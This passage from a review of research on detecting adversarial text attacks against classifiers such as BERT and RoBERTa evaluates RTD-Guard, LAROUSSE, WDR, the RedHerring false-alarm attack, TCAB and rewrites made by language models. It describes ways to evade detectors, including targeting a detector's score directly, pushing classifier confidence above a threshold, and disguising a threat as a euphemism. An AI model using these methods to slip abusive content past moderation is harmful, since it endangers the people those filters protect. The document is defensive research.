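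They also write that an attacker with full access could easily evade RDE by targeting its density score directly. They didn't run that attack, but approximated it by continuing to attack the classifier until it was 99% confident in the wrong label. The resulting texts evaded RDE but had more grammatical errors and were less similar to the originals. They also had higher perplexity, so a perplexity filter might catch some of them, though an attacker could try to evade both detectors at once.

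Zhu and colleagues ran no adaptive test on RTD-Guard, and they assume an attacker who can query only the classifier. Computation wouldn't have been a serious obstacle to such a test. TextFooler needs an average of 334 queries per AG News text, and RTD-Guard takes about 14 milliseconds to check a text. Checking every version that TextFooler tries would add about five seconds per text, or 80 minutes for 1,000 texts. An adaptive attack would probably need more queries, but even ten times as many would take less than a day.

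*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* presents LAROUSSE, a detector that measures how deep a text's internal representation lies among those of clean texts with the same label. It makes many random cuts through the clean representations and calculates the average share that fall on the same side as the incoming text's. A text near the edge has a low average. The score has no usable gradient, which the paper presents as protection against attackers who rely on gradients. This protection is weak because black-box attacks such as TextFooler and PWWS don't use gradients, and the paper doesn't test a black-box attack that targets LAROUSSE.

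Such attacks may well work. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier research on images in which attackers with partial knowledge of a detector could easily defeat it.

### Attacks that cause false alarms

An attacker can also try to make a detector useless by setting it off too often. *RedHerring Attack* tests this by adding words to a text that trigger the detector but don't change the classifier's correct label. A moderator who keeps seeing alarms about correctly labelled texts may ignore the detector or switch it off.

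The attack worked on detectors with and without dictionaries. Before the attack altered the texts, the detectors accepted most of them as clean. The attack lowered that share by an average of 62 percentage points for FGWS and 39 each for WDR and UAPAD (which adds a universal perturbation to the text). Short texts were the most vulnerable. With RoBERTa as the classifier on SST-2, WDR accepted 4.8% of the altered texts.

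If WDR accepted 4.8% of the texts in that test, its false positive rate was 95.2%. The paper lists the rate as 69.5%, which is actually the fall in accuracy.

Whether these alarms are false is debatable. Someone did alter the texts, and a company that wants to discard manipulated reviews might want them flagged. But they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the classifier's label didn't change, and checking them takes moderators' time. When three people judged whether an attack was happening, they agreed with the detector on 41% of these texts, compared with 67% of PWWS attacks and 87% of unaltered texts.

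The proposed defence is to ignore the detector when the classifier is very confident. With a confidence threshold of about 90%, FGWS correctly accepted 82.6% of the altered AG News texts, up from 34.9%, while the share of PWWS attacks it caught fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. However, an attacker can easily avoid detection by altering the text until the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong label.

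Training WDR on these texts helped only a little. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews with RoBERTa, its accuracy against a new round of the attack rose from 11.0% to 16.4%.

### How many alarms are correct

Even without an attacker who targets the detector, most alarms may be wrong if attacks are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of incoming texts that are adversarial, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

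$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose 1% of texts are adversarial and a detector catches 98% of them at a 10% false positive rate, about as well as RTD-Guard did on AG News. Out of 100,000 texts, it will correctly flag 980 and wrongly flag 9,900, so only 9% of its alarms will be correct. A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each alarm will need about 91 hours to check all 10,880.

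The next table shows how this changes with the share of attacks and the false positive rate, if the detector still catches 98% of attacks.

| Share of texts that are adversarial | 10% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% correct | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The columns for 1% and 0.1% are optimistic, because a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. The published tests are also too small to measure such low rates well. The set of 2,444 texts that Zhu and colleagues used for timing would contain about 1,200 clean texts if it was balanced. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about one of those would be a false alarm, so one more would roughly double the measured rate and one fewer would reduce it to about zero.

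In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, the LAROUSSE detector had an average AUC of 92.0% with BERT and 93.4% with RoBERTa. When set to catch 90% of attacks, it also flagged 32% of clean texts with BERT and 29% with RoBERTa. If 1% of texts were adversarial, about 3% of the texts it flagged would be actual attacks.

### Faults in the test design

Yoo and colleagues' main tests exclude failed attacks, which removes most BAE attempts and nearly all TF-adj attempts on AG News. TF-adj succeeded on only 5% of texts there, so RTD-Guard's perfect detection rate against it is based on at most a few hundred examples. On SST-2, TF-adj succeeded on about 80 of 1,700 texts, and Yoo and colleagues excluded it for that dataset.

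The even balance of clean and attacked texts is also unrealistic, and it inflates the F1 scores.

The choice of clean texts can also have a large effect on the results. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* repeated each test with ten random selections. For two of the attacks on IMDB, the false positive rate varied by more than 30 points between selections, so a small advantage in a single test may be luck.

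That paper extended the benchmark from four attacks to nine, including several that change spelling. Detection varied widely among them. When LAROUSSE was set to catch 90% of attacks on SST-2, its false positive rate was below 10% for TF-adj but above 70% for a misspelling attack by Pruthi and colleagues. A detector tested on only four word-level attacks could have similar unnoticed weaknesses.

All the attacks in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark come from TextAttack, a free software toolkit. This makes them easy to reproduce, but two programs can implement the same attack quite differently. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compares the TextBugger attack from TextAttack with the version from another toolkit, OpenAttack. On IMDB, TextAttack's version succeeded 57% of the time and OpenAttack's 79%. OpenAttack's version also changed more words.

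The victim models are old as well. Most tests use BERT (2018) or RoBERTa (2019), and some use simpler networks. Many companies now classify text with much larger language models, but few of these detectors have results for them. *RedHerring Attack* includes T5, a generative model also from 2019. The attack worked at least as well against T5, and on short reviews FGWS and WDR accepted no more than 12.5% of the altered texts.

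### A larger collection of attacks

TCAB (Text Classification Attack Benchmark) fixes some of these faults. It contains about 1.5 million successful attacks, made with 12 methods from both toolkits against three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Three of the six datasets contain film reviews or tweets about climate change, and the other three contain abusive comments. For the abusive comments, Asthana and colleagues attacked only texts that the classifier had correctly labelled toxic, since people have more reason to hide abuse than to make harmless comments look abusive.

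They limited each attack to 500 queries per text, which made the attacks much less successful. TextFooler succeeded on 51% of IMDB reviews, compared with 99% in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, where it used an average of 558 queries.

Asthana and colleagues also checked whether the attacks preserved the original label. Five people rated each of 5,581 attacked texts, and the label survived in 67.6% of cases. The figure was about 81% for abusive comments but only 48% to 52% for sentiment. These figures somewhat understate how often the label survived, because a positive or negative review counted as changed if its median rating was neutral. Even so, many of the sentiment attacks that detectors are supposed to catch probably changed the text's meaning, so the classifier's new answer may be correct.

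Asthana and colleagues trained a detector as a starting point for other researchers. It used a large set of measurements, including BERT's representation of the text, punctuation, awkward phrasing and the victim model's gradients. With RoBERTa as the victim model, its accuracy ranged from 90.5% on news comments to 97.3% on IMDB, compared with 50% for guessing. But it was tested on the same 12 kinds of attack it was trained on, so these results are weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

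The detector could often also identify which attack was used. It chose between 11 attacks and "clean", counting both versions of TextBugger as one attack. It was right 57% to 80% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Knowing which program an attacker used could help a company choose a defence or connect several attacks to the same person.

### When one word is enough

TCAB includes the review "the acting is amateurish", which RoBERTa and similar classifiers should label negative. One attack changed "amateurish" to "aateurish", and the classifier labeled the review positive with 91.2% confidence. Another changed the word to "enthusiastic", and the classifier again labeled the review positive, but with only 62.3% confidence.

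The misspelling is easy to spot without a synonym dictionary, since "aateurish" isn't a word. The other version, "The acting is enthusiastic", is ordinary English with nothing to detect, and the classifier correctly labels it positive. A detector that doesn't flag this text has arguably made no mistake, but the benchmark counts it as a missed attack.

Very short texts cause another problem for detectors that remove several words. RTD-Guard masks five tokens, which could be all of a four-word review. If the classifier then rated positive and negative as equally likely, RTD-Guard would flag any such review that the classifier had originally labelled with more than 80% confidence, even if nobody had altered it. Masking fewer tokens in short texts might help.

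### Newer attacks and texts written by language models

Newer word-level attacks do most of their searching in advance. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) first attack many film reviews and score each word swap by how often it changes the label, how much it affects the classifier's confidence and how well it preserves the meaning. The attack then applies the best swaps to a new text until the label changes. It succeeded 99.7% of the time with an average of 27 queries, about 30% fewer than the nearest competitor. A service that detects attackers by their large number of queries would have more trouble noticing this one.

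Enhos and colleagues also turned the list into a defence that assumes every text has been attacked and reverses the most harmful swaps. They report that it beat existing defences, including FGWS and RDE, against three of four attacks. Building the list takes less than an hour on one graphics card, and using it requires only table lookups. A dictionary can therefore still be competitive if it lists known attacks instead of synonyms. However, this list covers only film reviews and sentiment, and it would need updating when attackers found new swaps. The comparison with RDE also needs checking, because Enhos and colleagues wrongly describe RDE as measuring word importance with gradients.

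Language models can rewrite a whole sentence instead of swapping words. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "I want to kill you", which becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today". After the rewrite, a hate speech classifier no longer recognised the threat. The new sentence has no misspellings or rare words, and replacing individual words with synonyms won't restore the original.

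Success rates for such rewrites vary widely. Chai and colleagues list one test in which 90.7% of texts written by a language model fooled HateBERT, a hate speech classifier. In another test they list, rewrites fooled a BERT misinformation classifier 15.7% of the time. The tests used different tasks and instructions for the language model, so neither figure is a good general estimate. The detectors in Zhu and colleagues' comparison have no scores for attacks of this kind.

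Chai and colleagues propose a defence in which a language model rewrites the incoming text several times, keeping its meaning, and the system averages the classifier's predictions for the original and the rewrites. It doesn't look for altered words. If the classifier gives an attacked text a 5% chance of being harmful but gives ten rewrites an average of 80%, the overall average is 73%, and the system labels the text harmful. Their full system combines several classifiers and gives more weight to predictions that are likely to be reliable.

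This approach needs no synonym dictionary and could handle misspellings, word swaps and rewritten sentences. It depends on the language model preserving the harmful meaning, which may be difficult if its developers trained it to avoid abusive language. It also corrects the label without showing whether anyone altered the text.
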